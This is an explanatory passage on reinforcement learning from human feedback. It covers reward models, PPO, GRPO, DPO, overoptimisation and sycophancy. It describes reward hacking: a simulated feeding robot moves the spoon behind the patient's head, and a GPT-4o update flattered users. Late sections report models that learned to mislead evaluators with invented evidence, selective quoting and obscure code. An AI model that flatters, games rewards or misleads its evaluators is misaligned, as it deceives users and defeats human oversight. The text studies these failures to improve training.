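Whole trajectories are harder to judge than single answers. *Aligning Agents via Planning* (Wang, Hu et al., 2026) tested scalar models, generative models and general-purpose AI judges on pairs of trajectories in which agents used tools. In some pairs, the worse trajectory contained a fluent answer that contradicted the tool's output. All three were much less accurate on longer trajectories. For agents that operate a computer, *OSReward* (2026) describes about 90% judge accuracy as a common working minimum for training. The best judge it tested in July 2026, Claude Opus 4.8, reached 89.7%.

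A high benchmark score is useful, but it does not guarantee that a reward model will train a good policy. When Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models pick the best of 16 answers, benchmark scores had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of the chosen answers. They then used 17 reward models for reinforcement learning. Models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 produced about equally good policies, and some of the highest scorers barely improved the policy. Those high scorers had started from a different language model than the policy or had been trained on different prompts, so they were scoring text unlike their training data.

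### Why accurate reward models fail on new outputs

Developers normally test a reward model on comparisons they held back from training. These come from the same collection as the training data, so they contain the same accidental correlations. If careful answers also tend to have headings, a model that rewards headings will do well on both sets.

RM-Bench exposes this by separating content from style. The correct answer is presented more elaborately in its easy pairs, and the incorrect answer is in its hard pairs. *Patterning in Practice* lists scores of 88.9% on the easy pairs and 42.1% on the hard pairs for an earlier Skywork model with 27 billion parameters. The hard-pair score is worse than guessing, so style was outweighing correctness. The newer model with the 96.0% average scores 93.5% on the hard pairs, which shows that developers can largely remove a shortcut once they know to test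 for it.

Unnoticed shortcuts can end up in a released product. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces ChatGPT's increasingly frequent mentions of goblins and gremlins to a reward meant to encourage a playful "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, the reward tended to score outputs containing "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than other outputs for the same task. The words had appeared alongside playful writing, and the reward favoured the words themselves. OpenAI doesn't explain how it built the reward, so the case doesn't show that human comparisons caused the problem.

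Reward models can make larger errors on outputs unlike any in the comparisons, because the data do not determine the scores of those outputs. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) studied a simulated robot that feeds a patient with a spoon. A reward model trained on 52,326 comparisons, which were labeled using a known true reward, correctly predicted 97.6% of held-out comparisons.

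Almost every trajectory in the data approached the mouth from the front. The reward model had learned to assign higher reward to a smaller *signed* difference between the positions of the spoon and the mouth, instead of a smaller distance. In front of the face the two are equivalent, so moving from 20 centimetres away to 5 reduces both. Behind the mouth the signed difference is negative and keeps falling as the spoon moves away, so the predicted reward keeps rising. The trained robot therefore moved the spoon towards the back of the patient's head.

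This policy averaged 277 on the learned reward but −27 on the true reward. A policy trained on the true reward averaged 124 on the learned reward and 129 on the true reward. A simulated arm trained to reach for a target failed in a similar way. Its reward model was 96.6% accurate on held-out comparisons, but the arm folded up and spun, and it succeeded in only 10% of attempts, compared with 83% for an arm trained on the true reward.

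More comparisons of the same kind would not have helped the feeding robot much, because they would still have shown spoons in front of faces. Tien and colleagues recommend wider coverage and repeated rounds of feedback, the remedy that had worked for Pong. They also found that a reward model's accuracy on held-out comparisons poorly predicted how well the resulting policy behaved, and that higher accuracy sometimes came with worse behaviour.

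## Training the model against the learned reward

Language models start this stage in a better position than the robot that learned to feed the back of a patient's head, because they already answer most requests sensibly. Developers can therefore reward better answers while penalizing the model for moving away from the answers it would have given before this stage. The usual objective combines this reward and penalty, and the methods in use differ mainly in how they optimize it.

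### The objective and its penalty

For each prompt x, training looks for the policy π that maximises

average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The average reward is the mean score that the reward model gives to the policy's own outputs. The *reference model*, π_ref, is a frozen copy of the model as it was before reinforcement learning. The KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved from it:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = average of ln(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) over outputs y written by π

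The KL divergence is zero when the policy and the reference model give every output the same probability, and large when the policy often writes things that the reference model would almost never write. The coefficient β sets how heavily the training objective penalises this divergence, so a smaller β allows stronger optimisation against the learned reward.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) explains that the penalty keeps the policy close to the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate, and that it preserves variety. Preserving variety would require a penalty even if the reward model were perfect. Without one, the best policy is to give the single highest-scoring answer every time, which doesn't help someone who asks for a different birthday message.

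The penalty is imprecise because it depends on probabilities, not meaning. Dropping the word "not" from a medical instruction could incur a smaller penalty than rewriting the instruction in a friendlier tone.

For InstructGPT, OpenAI also tried mixing in next-token training on pretraining text, because reinforcement learning had made the model worse on public language benchmarks. According to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, this made little difference to raters' preferences.

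### The ideal policy

The objective has an exact solution:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

Each output's starting probability is multiplied by exp(reward/β). Z(x) is the sum of these products over all possible outputs, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one.

To see why this is the best policy, rearrange the solution to get r = β ln(π*/π_ref) + β ln Z. Putting this in place of the reward turns the objective into

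β ln Z(x) − β × KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term doesn't depend on the policy. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two policies are identical, so the maximum is at π = π*.

Suppose there are only two possible replies to the wedding invitation. The starting model writes the long excuse with probability 0.9 and the polite note with probability 0.1. The reward model gives the excuse a score of 0 and the note a score of 2.

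| | Long excuse | Polite note |
|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Reward | 0 | 2 |
| Product at β = 1 | 0.90 × e⁰ = 0.90 | 0.10 × e² ≈ 0.74 |
| Ideal probability at β = 1 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Product at β = 0.5 | 0.90 × e⁰ = 0.90 | 0.10 × e⁴ ≈ 5.46 |
| Ideal probability at β = 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.86 |

At β = 1, the ideal policy still writes the worse reply more than half the time. Always writing the polite note would give a reward of 2 minus a penalty of ln 10, or about 2.3, for a total of −0.3. The untrained model's total is 0.2, and the ideal policy's is about 0.49.

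Rewards affect the odds between two outputs only through their difference, so the arbitrary constant left in the rewards by training on comparisons has no effect. The scale of the rewards does matter, because doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. A value of β therefore means little unless the reward scale is also known.

An output that starts out a million times less likely than another needs about 13.8β more reward to become equally likely. So with a moderate β, training mostly reweights things the starting model could already do. The formula applies equally to mistakes in the reward model. At β = 0.5, overrating an output by two points multiplies its odds by about 55.

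Nobody can compute Z(x) for real text because it sums over every possible output, and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰⁰ outputs of 100 tokens. Developers therefore need methods that approximate the ideal policy from a manageable number of samples.

### One round of PPO

Text consists of separate tokens, so training cannot raise an output's score by making small continuous changes to it. Instead, *policy-gradient* methods generate outputs, score them, and make the tokens in the higher-scoring ones more likely. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) was the method that made RLHF work for language models. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues developed it on simulated robots and Atari games in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017).

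1. The policy writes an output for each prompt in a batch, and the software records the probability it gave to each token.
2. The reward model scores each finished output. The software also subtracts β × ln(π/π_ref) at every token, which makes the KL penalty part of the reward.
3. A *value model* predicts at each token how much reward is still to come. The difference between the reward that followed and this prediction is the *advantage*. If a note earns 2.0 where the value model predicted 1.4, the advantage is 0.6.
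4. Training makes tokens with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, within a limit. The value model also trains on the results, to improve its predictions.

The next round starts with new outputs from the updated policy.

The value model's prediction serves as a baseline. Without one, if all the scores were positive, training would raise the probability of every sampled output, and a mediocre one could gain because it was sampled more often. Subtracting a baseline removes much of this noise without changing the average direction of the update.

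The limit in the fourth step is PPO's main contribution. Let ρ be a token's current probability divided by its probability when the policy wrote it, and let A be its advantage. PPO maximises the average of

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A)

where "clip" holds ρ within the stated range, and ε is typically 0.2. Take a token that had a probability of 0.10 and a positive advantage. Once its probability passes 0.12, it stops contributing to the update. With a negative advantage, it stops contributing below 0.08. The limit applies only to movement in the intended direction. If changes meant for other tokens have pushed a good token down to 0.05, the formula still pulls it back up.

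Schulman and colleagues compared versions of the method on seven simulated robot tasks, using a scale on which a random policy scores 0 and the best result scores 1. Clipping at ε = 0.2 averaged 0.82. A KL penalty for moving away from the previous policy averaged at most 0.74, and using neither averaged −0.39, which was negative because of one task. These policies were tiny neural networks, so the evidence for clipping in language models comes more from later experience.

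Clipping discourages large changes in a single round, but small changes can accumulate over many rounds. A token that becomes 20% more likely in each round goes from a probability of 1% to 38% in twenty rounds. The KL penalty restrains the total distance from the reference model.

A drawback of PPO is that it needs four models (the policy, the reference model, the reward model and the value model), each of which may be a large language model. The value model is also hard to train well because it has to make a prediction at every token, while the reward model normally gives only one score, at the end of an output.

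### GRPO: a group average as the baseline

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which does without the value model. The policy writes a group of outputs for the same prompt, and their average score becomes the baseline:

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

If four wedding notes score 2.0, 1.0, 1.0 and 0.0, GRPO gives them advantages of about 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. Every token in an output gets the same advantage, so GRPO doesn't identify which sentences earned the score. The update uses PPO's clipping, but the KL penalty is a separate term in the loss instead of a deduction from the reward.

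The DeepSeek team used GRPO to train a model with 7 billion parameters on about 144,000 maths questions, with 64 outputs per question and β = 0.04. Its accuracy rose from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and from 46.8% to 51.7% on the harder MATH benchmark. These results compare the model before and after GRPO, so they don't show how well PPO would have done.

Dividing by the standard deviation can amplify noise when the scores come from a learned reward model. Four notes that score 1.01, 1.00, 1.00 and 0.99 get the same advantages as the four above, although a difference of 0.01 may be only noise. With right-or-wrong rewards, the division gives extra weight to questions that the policy nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong. Lambert describes a variant, Dr. GRPO, that omits the division. This also reduces the weight on hard questions where only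 one or two attempts succeeded, which may be the most useful ones.

If every output in a group gets the same score, all the advantages are zero and the policy learns nothing from the reward. Developers of reasoning models therefore often train only on questions that the starting model solves about 20% to 80% of the time.

Many of them also drop the KL penalty. *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026), a study of mathematical reasoning with tools, omits it and bases rewards on a rule-based check of the answer. Lambert attributes the trend to longer training runs and to rewards that are harder to exploit. That reasoning is sound for math problems with known answers, but much less reassuring for a reward model trained on people's choices, because the penalty is one of the main protections against that model's errors.

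### Best-of-N selection

The simplest method, best-of-N selection, requires no policy training. The model writes N outputs, the reward model scores them, and the user sees the highest-scoring one.

In the two-reply example, best-of-N returns the polite note unless all N attempts are long excuses, so the probability of the polite note is 1 − 0.9^N. This is 47% with six attempts, close to the ideal policy at β = 1, and 86% with nineteen, about the same as at β = 0.5. But best-of-N uses only the order of the scores, so it would return the polite note just as often if the note scored 0.01 higher than the excuse instead of 2 higher. With such a small gap, the KL-penalised policy would barely differ from the starting model.

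Best-of-N is easy to set up and undo, but each answer takes N times as much computing power to generate. It is also a common baseline for judging whether training was worthwhile. Lambert notes that the "Pro" tiers of chat products often use related techniques that apply more computing power to a single question.

*Rejection sampling* makes the improvement permanent by fine-tuning the model on the selected outputs. Successful versions have used 10 to 30 or more outputs per prompt. DeepSeek R1's developers used rejection sampling near the end of a reinforcement learning run to build a fine-tuning set of about 800,000 examples.

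### Direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) comes from reading the ideal solution backwards. The formula gives the best policy for a known reward, so it also gives the reward for which a known policy is best:

r(x,y) = β ln(π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β ln Z(x)

Z(x) is still impossible to compute, but the Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between the rewards of two outputs for the same prompt. Both rewards contain the same β ln Z(x), so it cancels. The probability that a rater prefers A to B becomes

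P(A beats B) = σ(β ln(π*(A|x)/π_ref(A|x)) − β ln(π*(B|x)/π_ref(B|x)))

The two-reply example confirms this. At β = 1, the probability of the polite note rose from 0.10 to 0.45, a log ratio of about 1.5, and the probability of the long excuse fell from 0.90 to 0.55, a log ratio of about −0.5. The difference is 2, the original gap in reward.

DPO puts the policy in training in place of π* and uses the same loss as a reward model:

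loss = −ln σ(β ln(π(chosen)/π_ref(chosen)) − β ln(π(rejected)/π_ref(rejected)))

Training can minimise this loss directly, without a separate reward model or any sampling. In tests on models of up to 6 billion parameters, Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO was better than PPO at controlling the sentiment of text, and equal or better at summarisation and single-turn dialogue.

DPO's derivation concerns the ideal policy, but a real dataset covers only a few of the possible outputs. Suppose the chosen and rejected outputs both start with a probability of 0.10. If training lowers them to 0.08 and 0.02, the loss at β = 1 falls from 0.69 to 0.22, even though the chosen output has become less likely. The total probability of outputs that nobody compared rises from 0.80 to 0.90. Lambert reports that DPO often lowers both probabilities in practice, and that the effect on the finished model is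 not well understood. This drop may be partly why methods that sample from the policy can do better.

### Fresh and stored samples

PPO and GRPO train on outputs that the current policy has just written, which researchers call *on-policy* training. Standard DPO trains on stored pairs, often written by an earlier version of the model or by other models. Stored pairs are easy to reuse, and two developers can train on exactly the same data. But the pairs become less useful as the policy changes. For example, once a model has stopped making long excuses, more pairs in which the long excuse loses won't show that its polite notes have become insincere.

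In PPO, the reward model scores the policy's latest outputs without new human judgements. If its training comparisons don't cover the behaviour in those outputs, more sampling can produce wrong scores faster. *DeepSeekMath* therefore also tried an iterative version of GRPO that retrains the reward model on the policy's latest outputs, mixed with 10% of older data. Each iteration also makes the current policy the new reference model, so the KL penalty no longer limits how far the policy moves in total from the original model.

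Online DPO is one way to train on fresh samples without PPO's complexity. The current model writes new pairs of responses during training, and an evaluator picks the better response in each pair. This keeps much of the benefit of on-policy training, because the data reflects what the model currently writes. Unlike offline DPO, however, it requires compute for sampling and an evaluator throughout training.

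Lambert cites several comparisons, some with controlled data, in which DPO, which trains on stored pairs, performed slightly worse than reinforcement learning, which trains on fresh samples. The evidence on which stored pairs work best is less consistent. The Tülu 3 project found in 2024 that it helps if some of the outputs come from the model being trained. A year later, the Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3 teams had success with pairs in which a 32-billion-parameter model wrote the chosen answer and a 0.6-billion-parameter model wrote the rejected one. They argued that the contrast between the two answers matters more than where they come from.

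On-policy training also seems to do less damage to existing abilities. In a 2025 experiment by Chu and colleagues that Lambert describes, a model learned to navigate city streets using compass directions and was then tested with left and right instead. Reinforcement learning raised its accuracy per step on the new version from 80.8% to 91.8%, while fine-tuning on fixed examples cut it to 1.3%. This is probably because a model training on its own outputs changes its other behaviour less. The experiment compared reinforcement learning with imitation, so it provides little evidence about how DPO would have done.

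Large projects usually generate outputs on one set of machines and update the policy on another, so some of the outputs used for training come from a slightly older version of the policy. Waiting for every output to finish before each update would leave hardware idle, especially when one answer runs to 100,000 tokens or needs many tool calls. The probability ratio ρ partly corrects for the delay, but it becomes unreliable when the two versions differ too much. This is a problem for long agent tasks, because the policy may change several times before a single attempt ends.

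### Choosing a method

| Method | What it needs | Outputs it uses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Policy, reference, reward and value models | Fresh | Memory, sampling and careful tuning |
| GRPO | Policy, a reward model or automatic check, and a reference model if there is a KL penalty | Fresh, in groups | Many outputs per prompt |
| Best-of-N | An unchanged model and a reward model | Fresh, for each request | N outputs for every answer |
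| DPO | Policy, reference model and labelled pairs | Stored | Obtaining suitable pairs |

DPO needs less memory than the table suggests. Developers can compute the reference model's probabilities once, save them and unload that model, which cuts peak memory use by about half.

For a small team that wants to improve a chatbot's style, DPO is the sensible starting point, and Lambert gives the same advice in the November 2026 edition. Data usually matters more than the choice of algorithm, and DPO makes it easy to try different data. Reinforcement learning is worth the extra effort when the policy has to improve well beyond its stored examples and something can reliably score its new attempts.

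All four methods are still used in 2026, in different roles. PPO was the standard around the time of ChatGPT's release, but many later projects moved to methods without a value model. GRPO is especially popular for training reasoning. Two newer related methods, GSPO and CISPO, address a problem with clipping in very large models. A rare but important token, such as the start of a key reasoning step, can quickly pass the clipping limit and stop contributing to the update. GSPO calculates one probability ratio for the whole output, and CISPO caps each token's weight but keeps the token in training.

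The published recipes now combine several stages. Developers use fine-tuning and extensive reinforcement learning to train separate specialist models in areas such as coding or mathematics. They then combine the specialists' skills in one final model through *multi-teacher on-policy distillation*, in which the final model generates its own outputs and learns to match the probabilities that the specialists assign to them. According to Lambert, Kimi K3 was trained with nine specialists, and DeepSeek V4 and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra with more than ten each. GLM-5 was trained with three stages of reinforcement learning before distillation. Other laboratories use different recipes, and the companies behind ChatGPT and Claude have not published theirs in full.

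## What goes wrong when the reward is optimised

PPO, GRPO, best-of-N and DPO all optimise a proxy reward, explicitly or implicitly, and this can go wrong in two ways. The reward model may mispredict what raters prefer, so that the policy learns to write things no rater would have chosen. Or it may predict their preferences correctly, but the raters prefer something that doesn't serve the user, such as a confident wrong answer. More labels help a lot with the first problem but much less with the second.

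### Overoptimisation

*Overoptimisation* means that the proxy reward keeps rising while true quality stalls or falls. It is an example of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

Measuring overoptimisation with people would be very expensive, because researchers need to know the true quality of the outputs at many points during training. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced people with the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT and treated its scores as the truth. They used this "gold" model to label 100,000 pairs of outputs, always marking the higher-scoring output as the preferred one. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels. They then optimised a policy against each proxy and scored the results with the gold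 model.

The proxy score kept climbing, while the gold score typically rose, flattened and then fell. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the policy and its starting point. Two simple formulas fitted the gold score:

best-of-N: gold score = d(a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d(a − b × ln d)

Here a and b are constants fitted separately for each method. Roughly, a describes the early gain and b the later decline. With a = 1 and b = 0.2, the gain from best-of-N peaks at 1.25 points at a KL divergence of about 6, then falls to zero at a KL divergence of 25. The researchers chose the best-of-N formula using data for up to 1,000 samples, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

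Reinforcement learning moved the model much further from its starting point than best-of-N did for the same improvement. A KL divergence that is safe for one method is therefore a poor guide to what is safe for the other.

Larger reward models had smaller values of b, so they withstood more optimisation. More data helped too, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, reward models of every size did little better than guessing. Training on four times as much data improved the gold score substantially, but training on the same data four times made no difference.

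A larger policy did not exploit the reward model more. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion because it started out better, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence. This is only weak reassurance about current models, because the comparison covered just two sizes of GPT-3. Gao and colleagues warned that the curves could no longer hold once a policy is capable enough to actively manipulate its reward model.

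Random error in the reward model can't explain the fall by itself. Suppose the proxy score is the true score plus independent noise, both normally distributed with the same spread. Picking outputs with high proxy scores then selects equally for quality and luck, so an apparent gain of 2 points is a real gain of 1, but the real gain never turns into a loss. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to outputs unlike those in the training comparisons, the same problem that misled the feeding robot.

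Methods without a separate reward model, such as DPO, also overoptimise. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for overoptimisation in reinforcement learning also fits these methods, using GPT-4's judgements as the measure of true quality. Correcting for answer length changed the trade-off between KL divergence and quality but did not eliminate the overoptimisation.

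The 2022 experiments produced no neat rule for the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, the achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(ln M, K)

Data and optimisation each limit the gain, and the lower limit applies. Under this rule, doubling the data justifies raising K by only about 0.7. The researchers tested the rule with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons, and growth as √(ln M) explained about 95% to 99% of the variation in peak gains. Growth proportional to ln M fitted almost as well for the smallest reward models, so the exact form is less certain than the steeply diminishing returns. The researchers used best-of-N and reweighted stored samples instead of training policies, so their values of K can't be assumed to hold for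 a PPO run.

### When a KL penalty fails

In the 2022 experiments, the KL penalty protected against the reward model's errors no better than stopping training early would have. Policies trained with the penalty had no higher gold scores than policies trained without it at the same distance from the starting model, though Gao and colleagues thought this might depend on their settings.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that the KL penalty can fail completely if the reward model makes rare but enormous errors. Suppose that for any large number t, a fraction 1/t² of the starting model's outputs are overrated by more than t points. Then one output in a trillion is overrated by more than a million points. A new policy could produce such outputs once in every 100,000 attempts and otherwise behave exactly as before. Its average reward would rise by at least 10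 points, but its KL divergence from the starting model would be only about 10⁻⁵ × ln(10⁷), or 0.00016. Almost any KL penalty would be too small to prevent this, even though the new policy would be no more useful to users.

Errors like these are *heavy-tailed*. If they were normally distributed with a standard deviation of one point, an overrating of a million points would be so improbable that the same trick would require a KL divergence of about 5 million.

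Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, and their scores looked light-tailed. The team also searched for text that the larger model overrated. Including the best example in 1% of outputs would have required a KL divergence of 13.35 and added about 0.026 to the reward. So this failure is probably not what limits ordinary RLHF, and developers can rule it out by capping the reward. In theory, relaxing the penalty keeps improving true quality when errors are light-tailed, but this result assumes that the errors are independent of quality. Kwa and colleagues doubt that this holds in practice, and a reward model that overrates long answers is a simple counterexample.

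### Fresh labels, ensembles and early stopping

Collecting new comparisons and retraining the reward model as the policy changes, which worked for Pong, should help here too. If the constants stay the same, then under the formula for reinforcement learning, covering the same distance d in k rounds rather than one adds b × d × ln k to the gold score. The second round would add 0.69 × b × d, but the fourth only 0.29 × b × d.

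*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) reports an experiment that ran four rounds of RLHF on a small policy, with a gold model in place of raters. In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200. When each round restarted from the original fine-tuned model, later policies kept positive scores even beyond that point. Training the reward model on all the comparisons so far gave the best results. Gains levelled off after three rounds, and a little overoptimisation remained with every method tested. Continuing from the previous round's policy was riskier, because a badly overoptimised policy often failed to recover.

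A remedy that takes fewer resources is to train several reward models and give lower scores to outputs on which they disagree. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained five reward models with different random seeds, on data in which a quarter of the labels were wrong. They scored each output by either the lowest of the five scores or the average minus a penalty for disagreement. With best-of-N, both methods eliminated overoptimisation and raised gold scores by up to about 75% over a single reward model. With PPO, the ensembles also needed a KL penalty of β = 0.01 to prevent overoptimisation. A single reward model needed β = 0.2, which noticeably reduced performance.

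Ensembles did less well with real human preferences. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, used best-of-N to choose summaries and measured how often a larger reward model preferred them to summaries from the starting model. Summaries chosen by a single reward model were preferred 85.3% of the time. For an ensemble of five, the figure was 87.3% when its members shared pretraining and 90% when each had its own pretraining run.

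But every reward model in the ensemble rewarded some of the same flaws. About 8% of the answers in the preference data were formatted as lists, and lists were no more common among the answers raters preferred than among those they rejected. After reinforcement learning against the ensemble, about half of the policy's answers were formatted as lists. In the summarisation task, the summaries doubled in length.

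As with raters' labels, averaging removes only the errors that reward models don't share. If J reward models have errors with variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ, the variance of their average error is

σ² × (1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J)

Five reward models with a correlation of 0.5 are therefore worth about 1.7 independent ones, and even a thousand would be worth less than two. Afrin and Shihab also prove in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) that a shared error can't be detected from the scores alone. If all five models overrate lists by the same amount, they agree perfectly. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) similarly finds that averaging works well for unbiased reward models, but that a shared bias limits what any ensemble can recover. Detecting that bias requires outside evidence, such as new human labels.

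Early stopping also needs outside evidence, because developers have to know when true quality has peaked. They can ask people to compare versions of the policy from different points in training, or score those versions with a second reward model, which is cheaper but less reliable. Eisenstein and colleagues found that an evaluator trained on the same preference data as the ensemble missed some reward hacking that a general-purpose AI judge detected.

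### How training amplifies sycophancy

Experiments with a gold model treat its labels as correct by definition, but real raters tend to favour agreeable answers. Training on their labels can produce *sycophancy*, in which the model agrees with or flatters the user even when this makes its answers less accurate.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when this happens. Let g be 1 for an output that shows some behaviour and 0 for one that doesn't. For the ideal policy under a KL penalty, the frequency of the behaviour on a given prompt changes by

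Cov(g, e^(r/β)) / Z

where r is the reward, Z is the average of e^(r/β), and both the covariance and the average are over the starting model's outputs. Z is always positive. So training makes a behaviour more common exactly when, among the starting model's outputs, it correlates positively with the exponential of the reward divided by β. (Shapira and colleagues use β for the inverse quantity, so their version has e^(βr).)

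An equivalent form is easier to use. If a fraction p of the starting model's outputs show the behaviour, the change is

p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z

where m₁ is the average of e^(r/β) among outputs with the behaviour and m₀ is the average among those without it.

Suppose a user is sure that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon. Out of 100 replies from the starting model, 80 correct the mistake, and the reward model gives each of these a score of 1. Another 16 agree curtly and score 0, and 4 agree while praising the user's knowledge and score 3. The agreeing replies average 0.6, so the reward model gives corrections a higher score on average.

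| β | m₀ (correcting) | m₁ (agreeing) | Share of replies that agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | | | 20% |
| 5 | 1.22 | 1.16 | 19% |
| 1 | 2.72 | 4.82 | 31% |
| 0.5 | 7.39 | 81.49 | 73% |

Under weak optimisation, the average reward determines whether sycophancy rises or falls, and it falls slightly, but under strong optimisation the four flattering replies dominate. A developer who tested only a lightly trained model could wrongly conclude that the reward discourages sycophancy. Best-of-N has the same weakness. With 16 samples, at least one flattering reply appears 48% of the time, and when one appears, it is always selected.

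If the starting model almost never agrees with the mistake, p(1 − p) is close to zero, so training has little to amplify. A model that is confident of its facts before RLHF is therefore less at risk.

The difference in rewards comes from comparisons between an agreeing and a correcting reply. If the Bradley–Terry model describes the raters well, the average reward favours agreement exactly when the average log-odds of choosing the agreeing reply are positive. Agreement can win most comparisons and still get the lower average reward, because a few pairs in which raters firmly reject a false answer can outweigh many in which they mildly prefer it. For example, if 60% of raters prefer agreement in nine pairs but only 1% do in a tenth, the average log-odds are about −0.09, and the average reward slightly favours correction.

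Researchers have not settled whether people should judge answers to their own prompts. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that doing so makes the bias stronger, but they did not test this.

The experiments used factual questions with a user's wrong belief added, for example "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure". A model wrote 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each prompt, and public reward models scored them. Agreeing replies had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. As the theory predicted, increasing N in best-of-N made sycophancy more common on those prompts and less common on the others. Although the reward discouraged sycophancy on most prompts, a version of the model trained with PPO was more sycophantic overall than the fine-tuned model it started from.

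The proposed remedy is to subtract a penalty from the reward whenever the model agrees with a false claim. The smallest penalty that prevents such agreement from increasing on a given prompt is β × ln(m₁/m₀), or zero if that is negative. In the Great Wall example at β = 1, it is about 0.57 points, which brings the share of agreeing replies back to 20%. Shapira and colleagues prove that, of all the policies that avoid an increase, the one this penalty produces stays closest to the ordinary RLHF policy.

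The paper does not test the penalty in training, though it cites earlier work in which subtracting an agreement score reduced sycophancy under best-of-N. The penalty also requires a reliable way to detect false claims and agreement with them, and the policy could learn to exploit errors in that detector. It also doesn't change how agreeing replies rank against each other. In the example, training raises the flattering share of agreeing replies from a fifth to about 83% with or without the penalty, even though the penalty keeps the model from being wrong more often than before.

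### The GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later.

OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, had together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. Automatic evaluations looked good, and users in a small trial liked the model. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but the release process had no specific test for sycophancy, and OpenAI launched the update.

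The theory would predict this if flattering replies earned the most thumbs-up. That explanation is plausible, but outsiders can't check it because OpenAI did not publish the rewards for replies that agreed with users and replies that corrected them. The user trial was unlikely to catch the problem because it measured approval, which training had just made the model better at winning. OpenAI later said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when the metrics looked good.

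### Wrong answers that convince raters

Readers can often recognise flattery, but a well-argued wrong answer is harder to spot. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) used 150 hours of human evaluation to test whether training makes wrong answers more convincing.

In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of around 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a Python program to solve an algorithmic problem. The researchers fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model for each task and trained it with PPO. Evaluators judged outputs from before and after PPO without knowing which were which. For question answering, 35 experienced readers had three minutes per output. For programming, 10 students had ten minutes and could run the code on their own test cases. Both groups earned more for correct judgements.

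The question-answering model was trained on two rewards in separate runs, one from people's judgements of arguments about such passages and the other from Chatbot Arena, a public website where users compare chatbots. The programming reward depended only on whether the program passed the two easiest tests for the problem.

| Reward used in training | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs accepted |
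|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering, judgements of arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Question answering, Chatbot Arena | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Evaluators approved more outputs after training, although the models were barely more accurate. The share of wrong outputs that evaluators accepted (the false positive rate) rose by 24.1 percentage points in the first question-answering run and 18.3 points in programming. An error rate of 58.5% is worse than the 50% expected from guessing between two possible answers.

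The trained question-answering model invented more plausible evidence, quoted the passage selectively and contradicted itself less. The trained programming model wrote tangled code with fewer helper functions, so evaluators relied on tests instead of reading it. Its wrong programs could pass every test an evaluator wrote, whereas before training they typically failed the first one.

Several checks support the finding. Evaluators put in at least as much effort when judging the trained model. They used the full three minutes in question answering and spent slightly longer on its programs (558 seconds against 540). Between 71% and 90% of evaluators made more errors after training, depending on the run. The statistical evidence is weakest for programming, which had only ten evaluators and a p-value of 0.049. When Wen and colleagues trained models on actual correctness, the models became more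 accurate and their wrong answers misled people far less often. The problem therefore seems to have come from the flawed rewards rather than from reinforcement learning in general.

The study's programming results are weaker evidence about RLHF than its question-answering results, though, because the programming reward didn't come from a model of human preferences. It imitated the way evaluators check code, and it correlated with their verdicts almost as well as they correlated with each other (0.59 against 0.63). But learning to pass two easy tests is closer to hacking automatic tests than to RLHF proper.

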